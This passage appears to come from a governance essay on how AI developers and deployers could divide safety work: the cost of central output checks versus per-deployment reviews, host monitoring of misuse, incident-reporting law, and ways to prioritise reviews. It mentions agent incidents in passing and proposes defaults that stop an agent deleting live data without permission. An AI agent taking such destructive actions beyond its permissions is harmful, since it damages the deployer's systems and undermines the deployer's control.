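| Dependence on context | The output is harmful almost anywhere | The same output helps some people and harms others |
| Number of deployments | Thousands use the same model in similar ways | There are few, or one is very unusual |
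| Who holds the information | The danger is visible in the text | Only the deployer knows the users, staffing and permissions |
| Cost | Wrong refusals do little damage | A cheap change of setting removes the hazard |

The number of deployments matters because a developer pays for better output checks once and can use them in every deployment. Suppose better checks cost $5 million and each review costs $50,000. With the figures above, a review costs about $4,200 for each harm it prevents. Better checks cost $1.7 million per harm prevented if the model has only one deployment, but about $4,200 if it has 400 similar deployments. With more than 400, better checks are the cheaper way to prevent a harm. If preventing a harm is worth more than either method costs per harm, both are worth paying for.

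Dependence on context works against this economy of scale, because a stricter filter for weight-loss advice would also cause needless refusals in every deployment.

### How developers and deployers could share the work

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal principle of the least cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For misuse, they suggest requiring model hosts to monitor their models and report abuse. A host can look at hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal a user's intentions far better than a single request does.

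By the same principle, developers should work on dangerous abilities, refusals and filters, and deployers should work on permissions, staffing and users. Jiao and colleagues propose a similar division for products that children use. Developers would test their models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results, while deployers would check users' ages, limit what the product can do and decide who responds in an emergency. They took this division from earlier work on governance because their own data do not record who built or deployed each system.

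Neither side has all the information it needs. Strauss and colleagues note that the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when another company connects its product directly to the model. They found little published research on how often those companies add their own safeguards. The developer may not know either, because Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not business customers who connected directly to the model.

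Deployers often cannot tell what a developer's tests covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to state which combinations of instructions, tools and users their evidence supports. A clinic could then see that nobody had tested the model with its patients or records system. The developer would also have to warn the clinic before changing the model. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can make such changes without telling deployers.

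Deployers seem to pay less attention to these risks. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before an incident of that type occurred. Companies had done so in 58% of cases where they had only supplied the AI system and in 24% where they had only deployed it. This evidence is indirect because such warnings address risks to the companies' finances, not risks to the public.

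The law puts little pressure on most deployers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's law applies only to a few leading developers and only to extreme events, and the same will be true of New York's from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI.

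A popular model may have tens of thousands of deployments, far more than anyone could review. The developer can still make all of them safer through its default settings. For example, the defaults could prevent an agent from deleting live data until the deployer deliberately allows it.

Developers can also test centrally for hazards that recur. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, and three classes contained 69 of the incidents. Running their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a developer could do it before every release. But 14 classes contained only one incident each, and a review of the particular deployment is more likely to find hazards that unusual.

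Those reviews should go first to the deployments that could do the most damage. Suppose a model has 10,000 deployments and reviewers have time for 250. Each deployer fills in a short form about what the system can do without approval, whether anyone can undo those actions, and who uses the system. If reviewers use the forms to identify 200 deployments that account for half of all deployment harm, and a review removes 30% of the harm in each, those reviews prevent 15% of the total. Reviewing 200 at random would prevent about 0.6%.

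The reviewers can use the other 50 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,800 deployments, to test whether the form works. Even if they find no serious hazard in the sample, up to about 6% of the 9,800, or nearly 600 deployments, could still have one. If they do find one, they can add a question to the form that would have caught it.

Many small deployers could not carry out a review even if asked. A company that sells the same appointment assistant to 300 clinics could review the standard version once, with its usual permissions and connections. Each clinic would then need to check only what differs in its own setup, such as which languages its patients speak and who answers urgent messages at night.
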